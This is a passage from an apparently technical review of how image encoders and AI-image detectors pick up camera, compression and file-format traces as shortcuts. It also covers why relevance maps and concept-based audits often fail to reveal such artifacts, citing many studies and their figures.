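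A larger training set made the problem worse. Among networks trained on 1,474 photographs, the grid improved some estimates slightly, while in similar networks trained on about 83,000 it largely determined the exact angle. (The two collections also differed in content.)

In both of these tasks, geometry links the trace to the answer, since the fringe depends on the patch's position and the grid turns with the picture. But a carton has no fixed relation to a lens or a file format, so such traces can help a network recognise cartons only if pictures of cartons tend to come from different cameras or software than pictures of other things.

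### What encoders retain about the camera

Ramos and colleagues tested whether encoders retain camera settings as well as compression settings. They collected FlickrExif, a set of 356,459 Flickr photographs from 2000 to 2024 whose files still contained the settings recorded by the camera. They took at most ten pictures a month from each photographer and never put the same photographer in both the training and test sets.

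The encoders could still infer the camera from a photograph's content, for example because people who photograph birds tend to use long lenses. *Temporal Image Forensics* (2025) reports that a published camera-identification method most likely relied on the content or colours of the scene. To limit the influence of content, Ramos and colleagues covered the central 95 per cent of each picture, leaving a thin frame from which the encoders could no longer recognise objects.

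A linear classifier trained on the encoders' output could still pick the camera's manufacturer out of nine more often than the 11 per cent expected from guessing. It was right more than 20 per cent of the time with every encoder trained on captions, and more than 30 per cent with some. It did better when the pictures were uncovered, which suggests that a picture's content and the camera settings are linked on Flickr.

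To test whether processing traces interfere with recognising objects, the researchers used a nearest-neighbour classifier. It finds the training pictures whose encoder output is most similar to the test picture's and chooses the most common class among them. Suppose the test picture is a dog saved at JPEG quality 75. In the matching condition, the training pictures of dogs also have quality 75 and all the others have quality 95. The conflicting condition swaps the two qualities in the training pictures.

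For some encoders, accuracy depended heavily on the condition. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while the interpolation method hardly mattered. Accuracy was usually only slightly lower when the training pictures had randomly chosen settings than when they all had the same setting. The compression itself therefore did little harm, and most of the effect came from its correlation with the class.

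These conditions are extreme, because the researchers reprocess the whole training set to suit each test picture. Even so, the effect on an ordinary network is modest. Stojnić and colleagues found a gap between the two conditions of 2.7 percentage points for JPEG and 4.2 for resizing in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Ramos and colleagues found the largest effects in encoders trained on captions.

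Camera settings are harder to test this way, since nobody can change the camera after taking the picture. Ramos and colleagues therefore took 730 pairs of photographs, called PairCams, in which a smartphone and an older digital camera captured the same scene from the same angle. Given one photograph, each encoder had to find its partner among pictures of other scenes. All 47 encoders did worse when the pictures of other scenes came from the same type of camera as the given photograph than when they came from the other type. One encoder's accuracy fell from almost perfect to less than 85 per cent.

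Because each pair shows the same scene, differences in subject can't explain this result. But phones and older cameras also differ in visible ways, such as how they render colour and how much of the background is in focus. The test therefore shows that camera type affects an encoder's output, but not that invisible traces cause the effect.

### Measuring how strongly settings and classes are linked

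Stojnić and colleagues, a team that includes Ramos, argue that encoders become sensitive to these traces because the traces are linked to classes in the training data. They measure the link with Cramér's V, which compares the number of pictures in each combination of class and setting with the number expected if the two were unrelated. Here is a small example with 200 pictures:

| | JPEG quality 75 | JPEG quality 95 |
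|---|---|---|
| Boats | 60 | 40 |
| Cartons | 40 | 60 |

Without a link, each cell would contain 50 pictures. The chi-squared statistic adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over all the cells, which gives 4 × 100/50, or 8. Cramér's V is then

V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1)))

where n is the number of pictures and k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. Here V is √(8/200), or 0.2. A classifier that called every quality-75 picture a boat and every other picture a carton would be right 60 per cent of the time.

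For ImageNet's JPEG settings, V is 0.047 in the usual 1,000-class version (ImageNet-1k) and 0.067 in the full version with about 21,000 classes (ImageNet-21k). In a two-by-two table like the one above, a V of 0.047 would mean that about 52 of the 100 boats had quality 75 instead of 50.

Part of even these small values is probably due to chance. If settings and classes were unrelated, random variation in the counts would still make V about √((m − 1)/n), where m is the number of rows or columns, whichever is larger, and n is the number of pictures. Assuming there are fewer settings than classes, this is about 0.028 for ImageNet-1k, with 1.28 million pictures, and 0.039 for ImageNet-21k, with about 14 million. Stojnić and colleagues report no correction for this. Subtracting the square of the chance value from V² and taking the square root leaves about 0.038 for ImageNet-1k and 0.054 for ImageNet-21k,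 so the link still appears to be stronger in ImageNet-21k.

Stojnić and colleagues compared four types of network trained on each version of ImageNet. The networks trained on ImageNet-21k retained more information about processing and camera settings, and this information interfered more with recognising objects. That fits their explanation, but ImageNet-21k also has about ten times as many pictures and many more classes, and either difference could affect what a network retains.

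### Tying JPEG settings to classes

They got much better evidence by assigning one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class. The settings combined 11 quality levels, from 75 to 95, with full or reduced colour resolution, so even the strongest compression was mild. If a share p of the images in each class has the assigned setting and the rest have random ones, V is approximately p. The researchers could therefore set the strength of the link between setting and class anywhere from 0 to 1 and train a new ResNet-50 each time.

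When the JPEG setting was not linked to the classes, a linear classifier could barely identify it from the network's output. As the link grew stronger, the classifier did better, and the gap between the matching and conflicting conditions widened. Resizing, the camera's manufacturer and the aperture also became easier to identify from the output, although the researchers had not linked any of these to the classes. Apparently the network had become more sensitive to fine pixel-level detail in general.

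They got similar results with two vision transformers, and also when they tied classes to 13 amounts of resizing instead of JPEG settings. In another version, they used a single setting for every picture in some classes and random settings for the rest. Linking 20 per cent of the classes this way seemed to have more effect than linking 20 per cent of the pictures in every class. But the first link is also stronger as measured by V, which is about √q when a share q of the classes is completely linked. That gives 0.45 for the first case, compared with 0.2 for the second.

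The network trained on pictures whose JPEG compression was strongly linked to their class kept the JPEG trace in its last layers, while the one trained on the original ImageNet began to discard it after the third of its five blocks. The first network also kept the trace of resizing, which had no added link to the classes.

### Camera settings and captions in LAION

Researchers can't randomly assign cameras to existing photographs, so the team selected pictures from LAION instead. They started with the roughly 40 million that had camera data and grouped the captions into 6,238 topics. Camera settings differed clearly between some topics. For example, football pictures had longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and bird and kitchen pictures differed in exposure time.

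They then built three training sets of 6.4 million pictures each. A camera setting here means a combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure time and ISO speed.

| Training set | How they chose the pictures | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger link | Only the 40 most common topics for each camera setting | 0.396 |
| Baseline | At random | 0.255 |
| Weaker link | Equal numbers from each topic for each camera setting | 0.166 |

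The researchers trained CLIP-style encoders on each set. Those trained on the set with the stronger link were consistently more sensitive to camera and processing differences when recognising objects, and were also the worst at recognising them overall. Those trained on the set with the weaker link tended to be the least sensitive and were the best at recognising objects. There was a less clear pattern in how much information about the settings could be read from the encoders' output.

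This experiment is closer to real conditions than the one with JPEG settings, because the links come from the photographs themselves. It is weaker causal evidence, though, because changing the links meant changing the photographs. Limiting each camera setting to 40 topics also removes unusual combinations, such as a football match photographed with a phone, and this loss of variety could itself make an encoder worse. Topics common in one set were generally common in the others, which makes a large difference in subject matter less likely.

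### Do the natural links explain the sensitivity?

The JPEG experiment shows that a link between settings and classes can make a network sensitive to the settings. Stronger links had larger effects. The researchers assigned the settings at random, so nothing about cartons or birds could explain the result.

It is less certain whether the links already in ImageNet are strong enough to matter. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the original ImageNet must contain some link, because a network trained on it was better at identifying JPEG settings than one trained with no link. But to remove the link, they saved every picture again with a randomly chosen setting. The second network was therefore trained on each class in all 22 settings, and this alone could have taught it to ignore compression.

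Another of their experiments makes the natural links look less important. They trained a network on pictures generated by Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and saved all of them with the same high-quality JPEG setting. They expected these pictures to have no traces linked to class. The network was nevertheless about as sensitive as one trained on photographs:

| Training pictures | JPEG setting identified | Amount of resizing identified | Accuracy gap, JPEG | Accuracy gap, resizing |
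|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 37.3% | 63.4% | 2.7 points | 4.2 points |
| Generated pictures | 29.9% | 61.6% | 2.0 points | 6.1 points |
| (Guessing) | 16.7% | 33.3% | – | – |

The researchers suggest that the generator had learned to imitate the traces in its training photographs and their links to particular subjects. A simpler explanation is that a network needs fine detail to recognise fur, fabric or leaves, and compression and resizing change that detail. In that case, some sensitivity would remain even if settings and classes were unrelated. Testing whether the traces in the generated pictures predict the class would help decide between these explanations.

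But a low V for a whole dataset can hide strong links in a few classes. If two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes each had a single JPEG setting and all the others were random, V would be only about 0.045. A network could rely heavily on the trace for those two classes while the average sensitivity stayed low. Calculating the link separately for each class would reveal those strong links.

The effects may also be larger in a new classifier than in the encoder's original task. If a developer gets all the pictures of one class from a phone app and all the others from an old archive, the link between camera and class is much stronger than in ImageNet, and a classifier built on an encoder that retains camera traces can easily use it.

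### Why training without labels helps only partly

Self-supervised encoders such as DINOv2, which learn from pictures without labels or captions, were generally the least sensitive in both studies. Stojnić and colleagues explain that these encoders are not trained to predict a class or a caption, so a link between camera settings and subjects does not directly help them in training. However, their training usually involves matching two altered crops of the same photograph. The crops share a lens, a sensor and a compression setting, and any of these can help to match them, as in the kinship benchmarks where both faces come from one photograph.

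How much a trace helps depends on how the developers alter the crops. DINOv2's training weakens the traces by changing colours, blurring some crops and turning some grey. Ramos and colleagues found that similar alterations made a CLIP-style encoder retain much less information about processing, even though it still learned from captions. The alterations may therefore explain more of DINOv2's advantage than the lack of labels does. But they can't explain all the differences between encoders, because SigLIP, which was trained without such heavy alterations, retains less information about JPEG settings than some other caption-trained encoders.

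Training without labels can strengthen the influence of the camera. Song, Park and Lee (2025), in *Exploring the Camera Bias of Person Re-identification*, studied networks that match pictures of the same person from different surveillance cameras. Some of these networks are trained without identity labels, by grouping similar pictures and treating each group as one person. If some early groups contain pictures that are similar mainly because they come from the same camera, the network then trains on group labels that partly describe the camera.

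Song and colleagues grouped the pictures by each network's output and scored how closely the groups matched the cameras, on a scale from 0 to 100. Grouping the training pictures correctly by person would score 21.1, because people don't appear equally often on every camera. Two networks trained with the correct identities scored 23.2 and 24.4. Three networks trained on their own groupings of the pictures, without information about the cameras, scored between 29.3 and 34.7. Each surveillance camera also has its own background, angle and lighting, so lens and sensor traces are probably only part of what these networks picked up.

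## File format and compression in tests for AI-generated images

In ImageNet, compression settings differ only slightly from class to class. They differ much more in datasets for training detectors of AI-generated images, because the two classes come from different sources. Researchers usually collect the real photographs from the web, as JPEGs of many sizes. They produce the other class with an image generator, at a fixed size, and often save these images as PNG files, a format that loses no detail.

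A detector receives only the decoded pixels, but these still contain traces of compression and resizing. Many detectors first resize every picture to 224 pixels across. This reduces the width of a 450-pixel-wide photograph by about half, but that of a 256-pixel-wide generated picture by only an eighth, so the resizing traces differ between real and generated pictures.

The problem predates modern image generators. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024), in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, trace it to at least 2013, when researchers noticed that the edited and unedited photographs in a dataset had different JPEG qualities. It can also occur when both classes have the same format and size. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, tested detectors on 2,000 faces, all 1,024 × 1,024 pixel JPEGs, and found that the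 compression information in the file header was enough to tell the real faces from the generated ones.

### The bias in GenImage

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, examined six detection datasets. In all six, the generated pictures were PNGs and all or most of the photographs had been saved as JPEGs. One, GenImage, combines ImageNet's photographs with about as many pictures from eight generators. Most of the photographs have a JPEG quality of 96, and the generated pictures come in four sizes from 128 to 1,024 pixels square.

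The researchers trained each ResNet-50 detector on pictures from one of eight generators and tested it on pictures from all eight. When they compressed the test pictures at quality 95, a level of compression people would hardly notice, average accuracy was 53.9 per cent, close to guessing, because the detectors classified generated pictures as photographs.

Compression might have erased the traces left by the generators, so the researchers also tested a detector on real photographs of faces stored as PNGs. It classified 80.5 per cent of them as real, rising to 94.8 per cent after compression at quality 95 and 100 per cent at quality 60. Real photographs have no generator traces to erase, so the detector must have associated compression with real images.

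To remove the format and size cues, Grommelt and colleagues built a matched training set. They kept only photographs with a JPEG quality of 96 and sides between 450 and 550 pixels. For the generated class, they took images from the three generators that produce 512-pixel images and compressed them at quality 96. They also balanced the two classes by subject. This reduced the training set from 320,000 images to about 75,000, but average accuracy across generators rose from 71.7 to 82.7 per cent for ResNet-50, and from 74.1 to 85.8 per cent for Swin-T, a type of vision transformer.

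Accuracy fell in one case, by about 7 points, for detectors trained on Stable Diffusion and tested on Wukong, a generator with the same output size. This suggests that their original score depended partly on image size.

Matching the training pictures did not make the detectors robust to compression. Matching them only for compression raised average accuracy on test pictures of quality 60 from 50.6 to 55.1 per cent. Matching removes the shortcut, but it can't restore generator traces that compression has destroyed.

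### Repairing only one class

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) found in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* that trying to solve the problem by converting generated pictures to the photographs' format can create a new shortcut. They collected 169,751 photographs from online shop reviews, all in the compressed format WebP, and 16,776 generated pictures saved as JPEGs. They measured performance with the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0.09 for guessing on their test set.

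Their best detector's score fell from 0.9999 to 0.7254 when they converted the generated test pictures to WebP. The scores of five public detectors changed by at most 0.07 in the same test, so generated pictures were still detectable after conversion.

The researchers then converted the generated training pictures to WebP too, and the retrained detector scored 0.9976 on converted test pictures. But it detected only 24.7 per cent of generated pictures in their original format, giving them a median probability of 0.0004 of being generated. It had apparently learned to recognise the researchers' conversion, which only the generated pictures had gone through.

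Putting both classes through the same final conversion worked much better. It raised the score on the original files by an average of 0.176 in a comparison that isolated its effect from that of another change to the detector. However, the final conversion doesn't erase everything earlier software did to a picture. When the researchers saved 3,000 test pictures in eight different ways, the improved detector's answer still changed for 33 per cent of the pictures in at least one version.

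Grommelt and colleagues point out that random JPEG compression during training has a similar weakness. It compresses the photographs a second time but the generated pictures only once, and compressing an image twice leaves different traces than compressing it once.

### Training on matched pairs

A more thorough approach makes each generated picture from a photograph, so that the two have the same content and size. *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (2024) does this with the autoencoder built into many generators, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and then decodes it. The result looks almost identical to the photograph but contains the decoder's traces.

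Guillaro and colleagues trained their detector, B-Free, on 51,517 photographs and a copy of each one that they regenerated with Stable Diffusion 2.1, including its noise-removal steps. They also made versions with one object replaced, and trained on large crops to avoid resizing. The table shows average results on pictures from several newer generators and from social networks. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on real and generated pictures.

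| How they made the generated training pictures | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From a written description of each photograph | 93.5% | 61.9% |
| By passing each photograph through the autoencoder | 94.6% | 80.7% |
| By regenerating each photograph | 94.7% | 81.4% |
| By regenerating, with replaced objects and further alterations | 99.3% | 96.4% |

Closer pairing raised accuracy by almost 20 points but hardly changed the AUC. The first detector already ranked most generated pictures above most photographs, but its scores often fell on the wrong side of the fixed threshold. Pairing therefore seems to have helped mainly by making the threshold work for pictures from new sources. All four versions also used random blurring and JPEG compression in training, so the table doesn't measure the effect of format alone.

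Even a photograph and its reconstruction by an autoencoder can differ in compression history. Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, found that autoencoders tend to restore fine detail that JPEG has removed from the photograph. A detector can then learn to treat fine detail as a sign that an image is generated. SAFE, an existing detector, caught 93 per cent of such reconstructions, but far fewer after the researchers removed the finest detail.

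Chen and colleagues' solution is to copy the finest detail from the photograph into the reconstruction and then blend the two pictures slightly. They tested it on a version of GenImage in which all generated pictures were compressed at quality 96. Balanced accuracy was 95.5 per cent, compared with 86.2 per cent for the same network trained on ordinary reconstructions. SAFE scored 50.3 per cent, no better than guessing.

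Part of SAFE's loss may be unrelated to a format shortcut, since a generator can leave a real fingerprint in fine detail and compression can damage it. Matched pairs might also improve a detector even without a format shortcut, because slightly altered photographs help it learn where the range of real pictures ends, as *Beyond Artifacts* (2025) suggests.

Matched pairs also limit which traces a detector can learn. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) notes that reconstructions from a single source contain only some of the traces that different generators leave. Guillaro and colleagues expect their detector to fail on a future generator that works in a completely different way.

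### Separating a fingerprint from a format cue

The most informative test varies a picture's origin and its compression independently. Researchers take photographs and generated pictures of similar subjects and size, none of which have ever been compressed, then compress each class separately and test every combination. When the photographs are PNGs and the generated pictures are JPEGs, a detector that relies on a generator's fingerprint should still separate the classes, but one that has learned to associate JPEG with real photographs will label the photographs as generated and the generated pictures as real.

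In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) measure how JPEG compression changes a detector's scores, where 0 means "real" and 1 means "generated". For each image, they subtract the score before compression from the score afterwards. They average these changes separately for real and generated images over a range of JPEG qualities. For an overall figure, they add the two class averages at each quality, take the absolute value of each sum, and average the results.

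They first trained three small detectors with known differences in compression, then tested published ones:

| Detector | Change for photographs | Change for generated pictures | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random compression of both classes in training | +0.08 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Only the training photographs compressed | −0.49 | −0.57 | 1.06 |
| Only the generated training pictures compressed | +0.62 | +0.25 | 0.88 |
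| AIDE | −0.55 | −0.53 | 1.07 |
| DRCT | +0.22 | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| B-Free | +0.05 | −0.09 | 0.08 |

AIDE's results closely resemble those of the small detector trained on compressed photographs and uncompressed generated pictures. AIDE was trained on photographs from ImageNet, whose pictures are mostly JPEGs, and on generated pictures from Stable Diffusion. This makes a format shortcut likely, although Ricker and colleagues suggest that AIDE's reliance on frequency information may also explain its sensitivity. On these pictures, AIDE's accuracy rose on average with compression, so an ordinary robustness test would not have revealed the problem. Of the six published detectors that Ricker and colleagues tested, B-Free was the least sensitive to JPEG, but each of the six was affected by at least one kind of processing.

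The overall figure can be high even when a detector uses no format shortcut. If the detector relies only on a generator's fingerprint, compression that erases the fingerprint will lower the scores of generated pictures but leave those of photographs near zero. The change for photographs is better evidence of such a shortcut, because they have no fingerprint to erase.

*A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) describes a detector whose main experiments used JPEG photographs and PNG generated pictures. As a check, the researchers retrained it on PNGs only, and it did well on PNGs and on JPEGs of quality 95 and 75. The method can therefore work without a difference in file format, but the original detector may still have used that difference, and the test never gave the two classes different formats. Saving a JPEG photograph as a PNG also preserves its compression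 traces.

Saving all pictures in the same way at least rules out differences in the last save as an explanation for a detector's results. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) gave every picture identical JPEG quantisation tables, which list the step sizes used for rounding.

Format differences can distort a test even if the detector was never trained on the dataset. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested a method that measures how well an autoencoder can reproduce a picture. On GenImage, strong compression seemed to improve one version's AUC from 0.740 to 0.762. When the researchers first saved all the pictures as quality-95 JPEGs, the increase halved, and almost all of it came from one generator, BigGAN.

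### A shortcut for objects, a signal for forensics

An encoder meant to recognise cartons should ignore how the images were compressed, but a detector of generated images needs some of the fine pixel detail that such an encoder would discard. Stojnić and colleagues found evidence of this conflict when they reused their ResNet-50 networks, which they had trained on ImageNet with different links between JPEG settings and classes, to detect generated images. They gave each test picture the label, "real" or "generated", of the example with the most similar network output.

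The network trained on the original ImageNet averaged 57.3 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for guessing. The networks trained with strong links did better, but the gains varied. For pictures from the generator CRN, accuracy was 57.3 per cent with the original network, 64.7 with half the training pictures linked and 61.3 with all of them linked. For DALL-E pictures, it stayed between 57.4 and 57.5 per cent.

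Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the links made the networks rely more on low-level detail, which helps detection. But they followed the method of an earlier study, and Grommelt and colleagues report that the photographs in that study's dataset are JPEGs while the generated images are PNGs. If their test had the same difference, some of the improvement could come from recognising JPEGs. Repeating the test with both classes compressed in the same way would help to show whether it does.

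The conflict may be less serious if developers can retrain the whole encoder. Guillaro and colleagues built B-Free on a version of DINOv2, one of the encoders least sensitive to camera and compression traces. Balanced accuracy was 68.5 per cent when they trained only a new last layer and 95.2 per cent when they trained the whole network on the same pictures. An encoder can therefore be a good starting point for a detector even if its output contains little of the necessary detail, but the retrained copy may be worse at ignoring compression when recognising objects.

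### When the format stands in for the phone

File format can also interfere with forensic methods for identifying the camera that took a photograph. *Evaluating Deep Learning and Traditional Approaches Used in Source Camera Identification* (Ozaman, 2025) compared three methods on 68 photographs from four phones. The Xiaomi and Samsung phones saved JPEGs, while the two iPhones saved HEIC files, a different compressed format.

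A classifier based on the wave patterns JPEG uses correctly identified the phone that took 19 of 21 test photographs. One based on sensor noise got 15 right, and a small neural network got 6. Ozaman warns that the first result may partly reflect the file format. That result is probably also too high because one preparation step used the test photographs.

Format can't explain the whole result. A rule that assigned every JPEG to the Xiaomi and every HEIC file to one of the iPhones would get 11 of the 21 right. The classifier also distinguished phones that used the same format, identifying all 11 Android photographs and 8 of the 10 iPhone photographs correctly. But phones that use the same format can still compress and process pictures differently, so these results don't show that the classifier recognised the sensors.

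Whether using compression settings counts as a shortcut depends on the purpose. An investigator can reasonably use them to identify which model of phone took a picture, but they are little help in telling apart two phones of the same model with the same software. Ozaman's experiment couldn't test the latter because it had only one phone of each model.

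## What audits by relevance map miss

Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that without relevance maps, the classifier's reliance on the tag in PASCAL horse images would have gone unnoticed. Maps have the advantage that an auditor can examine one without already suspecting a particular problem.

One success doesn't show how often relevance maps reveal artifacts, because the artifacts they miss go unreported. To measure how often they work, researchers plant artifacts in training images, confirm that a model uses them, and then check whether the maps reveal them.

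### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate a child's age group from a hand X-ray, grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognise dog breeds. They tied one class to an artifact, which was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the artifact, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes and calculated

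spurious score = pictures that switch to the tied class / pictures assigned to other classes before

If a network assigns 800 pictures to other classes and 720 of them switch, the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a network as relying on the artifact if its score was above 0.85. For comparison, they used normal networks that scored below 0.1 for every artifact and class.

They tested four kinds of relevance map, all of which use the score's sensitivity to small changes in the pixels. They compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the artifact, using a similarity measure that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. These are the results for two of the methods on pictures with the hospital tag:

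| Task | Method | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hand X-rays | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knee X-rays | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether a network relied on it or ignored it. For dogs, the gradient map was closer to the ideal map in the network that ignored the tag than in the one that relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even though the researchers knew where to look.

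An auditor who doesn't know about a tag may also look only at pictures without it. PASCAL has about 110 tagged horses among 9,963 pictures, so a random sample of 50 has a 57 per cent chance of including none. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this situation by comparing maps of untagged pictures from the two kinds of network. The maps differed quite a lot with three of the four methods, but such differences can't identify a tag that isn't in the picture. An auditor also rarely has a normal network for comparison.

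The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw relevance maps, others saw concept scores or the training pictures that most influenced a prediction, and the rest saw only the predictions. The researchers told one group about possible artifacts. The table gives median answers.

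| What people saw | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Shortcut, not told | Shortcut, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who saw concept scores and had been warned about possible artifacts rejected the classifier that used a shortcut. Relevance maps made people who had not been warned somewhat less willing to recommend it, but their median answer was still neutral. The warning also lowered the median rating of the normal classifier from 4 to 3 among people who saw either concept scores or predictions alone.

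*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may be effective even for unknown artifacts, and proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on this task. For an audit, however, a person must also be able to interpret the explanation correctly.

### Captions that people misread

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested this with captions, a highly visible artifact. They wrote a word at the bottom of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions in which the word matched the picture to different degrees. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to measure how much each depended on the words. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, even the one trained on captions that were always correct.

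Fifty people then looked at relevance maps from two of the networks and rated how important the picture and the caption were. They got the right answer 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. For the cabs with correct captions, they thought the caption mattered more, although the network mainly used the cab. An auditor could have made the same mistake and reported a serious shortcut.

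The study used only two map methods, and whenever one conveyed the right answer, the other did not. Better maps may help, as in Achtibat and colleagues' experiment with black borders, but its participants knew which artifact to look for.

### Labels that only an artifact can predict

A network may use a planted artifact and the object together, so planting an artifact isn't enough to establish what a correct map should look like. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solved this by assigning one of two labels to each bird photograph at random and adding an artifact to every photograph with one of the labels. The bird then gave no information about the label, so a network with nearly perfect accuracy had to be using the artifact, and nearly all the relevance should have been in the area the artifact changed.

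In one study, researchers trained 100 networks with five kinds of artifact: a watermark, blur, and changes in brightness, hue or pixel noise. Seventy networks were more than 95 per cent accurate. None of the five map methods consistently put nearly all the relevance in the right area. When that area covered 40 per cent of the picture, the best method, SHAP, put 69 per cent of the relevance there on average, compared with 40 per cent for a random map.

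The maps were often better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence. If a network learns to label watermarked images as tern A and unmarked ones as tern B, its tern B predictions depend on the empty patch of sky where a watermark would be. A map that highlights the bird in such a picture misrepresents the decision. SHAP also worked less well on smaller watermarks, which auditors are most likely to overlook.

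### Bright marks that a network never learned

The tests above do not explain why a map highlights a tag that the network ignores. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) argue that maps mostly reflect how conspicuous a feature is. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same pictures. In the first, 80 per cent of dogs and 20 per cent of cats had a watermark. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had one, so it did not help to tell them apart. The third had no watermarks.

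They then made a watermarked copy of every test picture and compared the average relevance per pixel inside the watermark with the average over the whole picture. They used LRP with two rules, including the settings from the horse study, and three other methods. The ratio was generally about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, whichever version of the training data was used. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in this ratio, while whether it had been a clue in training or evenly spread between the classes explained only 2 to 3 per cent. The ratio was highest in networks trained without watermarks.

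The researchers also reversed the brightness values, so that dark pixels had high values, and trained new networks. The reversal doesn't change what the pictures show. LRP's epsilon rule now assigned watermarked areas less relevance than before the watermark was added, while the alpha-beta rule still assigned them more. An auditor could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the rule.

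These results are a strong warning against treating a bright watermark in a relevance map as proof of a shortcut, but they don't mean that the maps were unrelated to the networks. Clark and colleagues used the absolute value of the relevance, which combines evidence for a class with evidence against it. An unfamiliar watermark can also affect a network's output. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 89.8 per cent on clean pictures, 87.1 when half of each class had the watermark, and 84.7 when mostly dogs had it. The watermark evidently tended to push dogs towards "cat". The maps may therefore have correctly shown that the watermark affected the score, even though the networks had not learned it as a shortcut.

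The horse-tag finding holds despite this criticism because removing and inserting the tag changed the classifier's prediction. The neural network's relevance map of a tagged photograph also highlighted the horse and rider instead of the tag, so a conspicuous mark doesn't always dominate a map.

### Why a correct map can still mislead

An auditor can miss a shortcut that covers the whole picture, even if the relevance map is perfectly accurate. If a classifier relies on a compression trace across a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, and the relevance is spread evenly, each pixel gets 0.002 per cent of it. A tag that covers 1 per cent of the picture and has the same total relevance would be 100 times as bright per pixel. The trace would appear as a faint, even background in which no region stands out.

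A map also doesn't show which property of a highlighted area the network used. If a chest X-ray classifier relies on image sharpness, the map may be brightest over the lungs, where fine detail can be sharp or blurred, and a radiologist would probably find this reassuring.

Finally, someone has to recognise the highlighted feature as a mistake. Most people know that a copyright notice is not part of a horse, but it takes a specialist to know whether a bright spot on a scan is a sign of disease or a result of how the scanner works. Clustering the maps leaves fewer to inspect, but a person still has to make this judgement, and SpRAy missed some artifacts. People can also deliberately alter models or images to make the maps misleading.

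### Testing for a named concept

Concept-based audits test whether a particular feature affects a network's predictions, rather than which parts of an image do. An auditor collects images with the feature, such as a ruler, and images without it, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups by the network's internal activations. The direction that separates them is the concept activation vector (CAV).

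Kim and colleagues' method, TCAV, measures whether a small step in that direction raises the score for a class. If v is the CAV and g lists how quickly the score rises with each internal value, the sensitivity is

S = g · v

For g = (2, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so moving towards "ruler" raises the class score. The TCAV score is the share of pictures in the class for which S is positive. In the caption experiment, this share closely matched how much the networks depended on the picture.

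A CAV doesn't need a location, but in Adebayo and colleagues' tests TCAV still had difficulty with blur, which covers the whole picture, even when they tested for it by name. It did reveal the tag and the stripes. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, the scores didn't show that a network was using a tag. An auditor using TCAV therefore has to think of the artifact first, whereas the main advantage of relevance maps is that they don't require this.

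*Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (2023) reports that concept-based explanations also depend heavily on the dataset of pictures used to define the concepts. In one example, an explanation of the class "bedroom" combines 37 concepts, some of which are harder for a model to learn than "bedroom" itself.

### How ICON handles correlated artifacts

A concept can also appear important because it coincides with another one that the network uses. Suppose most melanomas in an auditing set have a dark microscope edge and no other pictures do. A network that detects melanoma and ignores the edge will still give melanomas different outputs from other pictures. A linear probe, a simple model that predicts a feature from those outputs, can then predict the edge by predicting melanoma.

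Rane and colleagues designed ICON to avoid this error. It measures how much of the variation in a layer's output each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the class. It finds the weighted combination of concepts and the weighted combination of internal values that vary together most strongly, then subtracts them and repeats the search on what remains. Within each combination, it adds the concepts one at a time, starting with the largest weight, and credits each with only the variation the earlier ones didn't explain. The concepts' shares, the class's share and an unexplained share add up to 1.

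For example, suppose melanoma alone explains 60 per cent of the variation, the edge alone 40 per cent, and both together 61 per cent. If melanoma has the larger weight, ICON assigns 60 per cent to melanoma and 1 per cent to the edge. A method that scores each concept separately would report 40 per cent for the edge.

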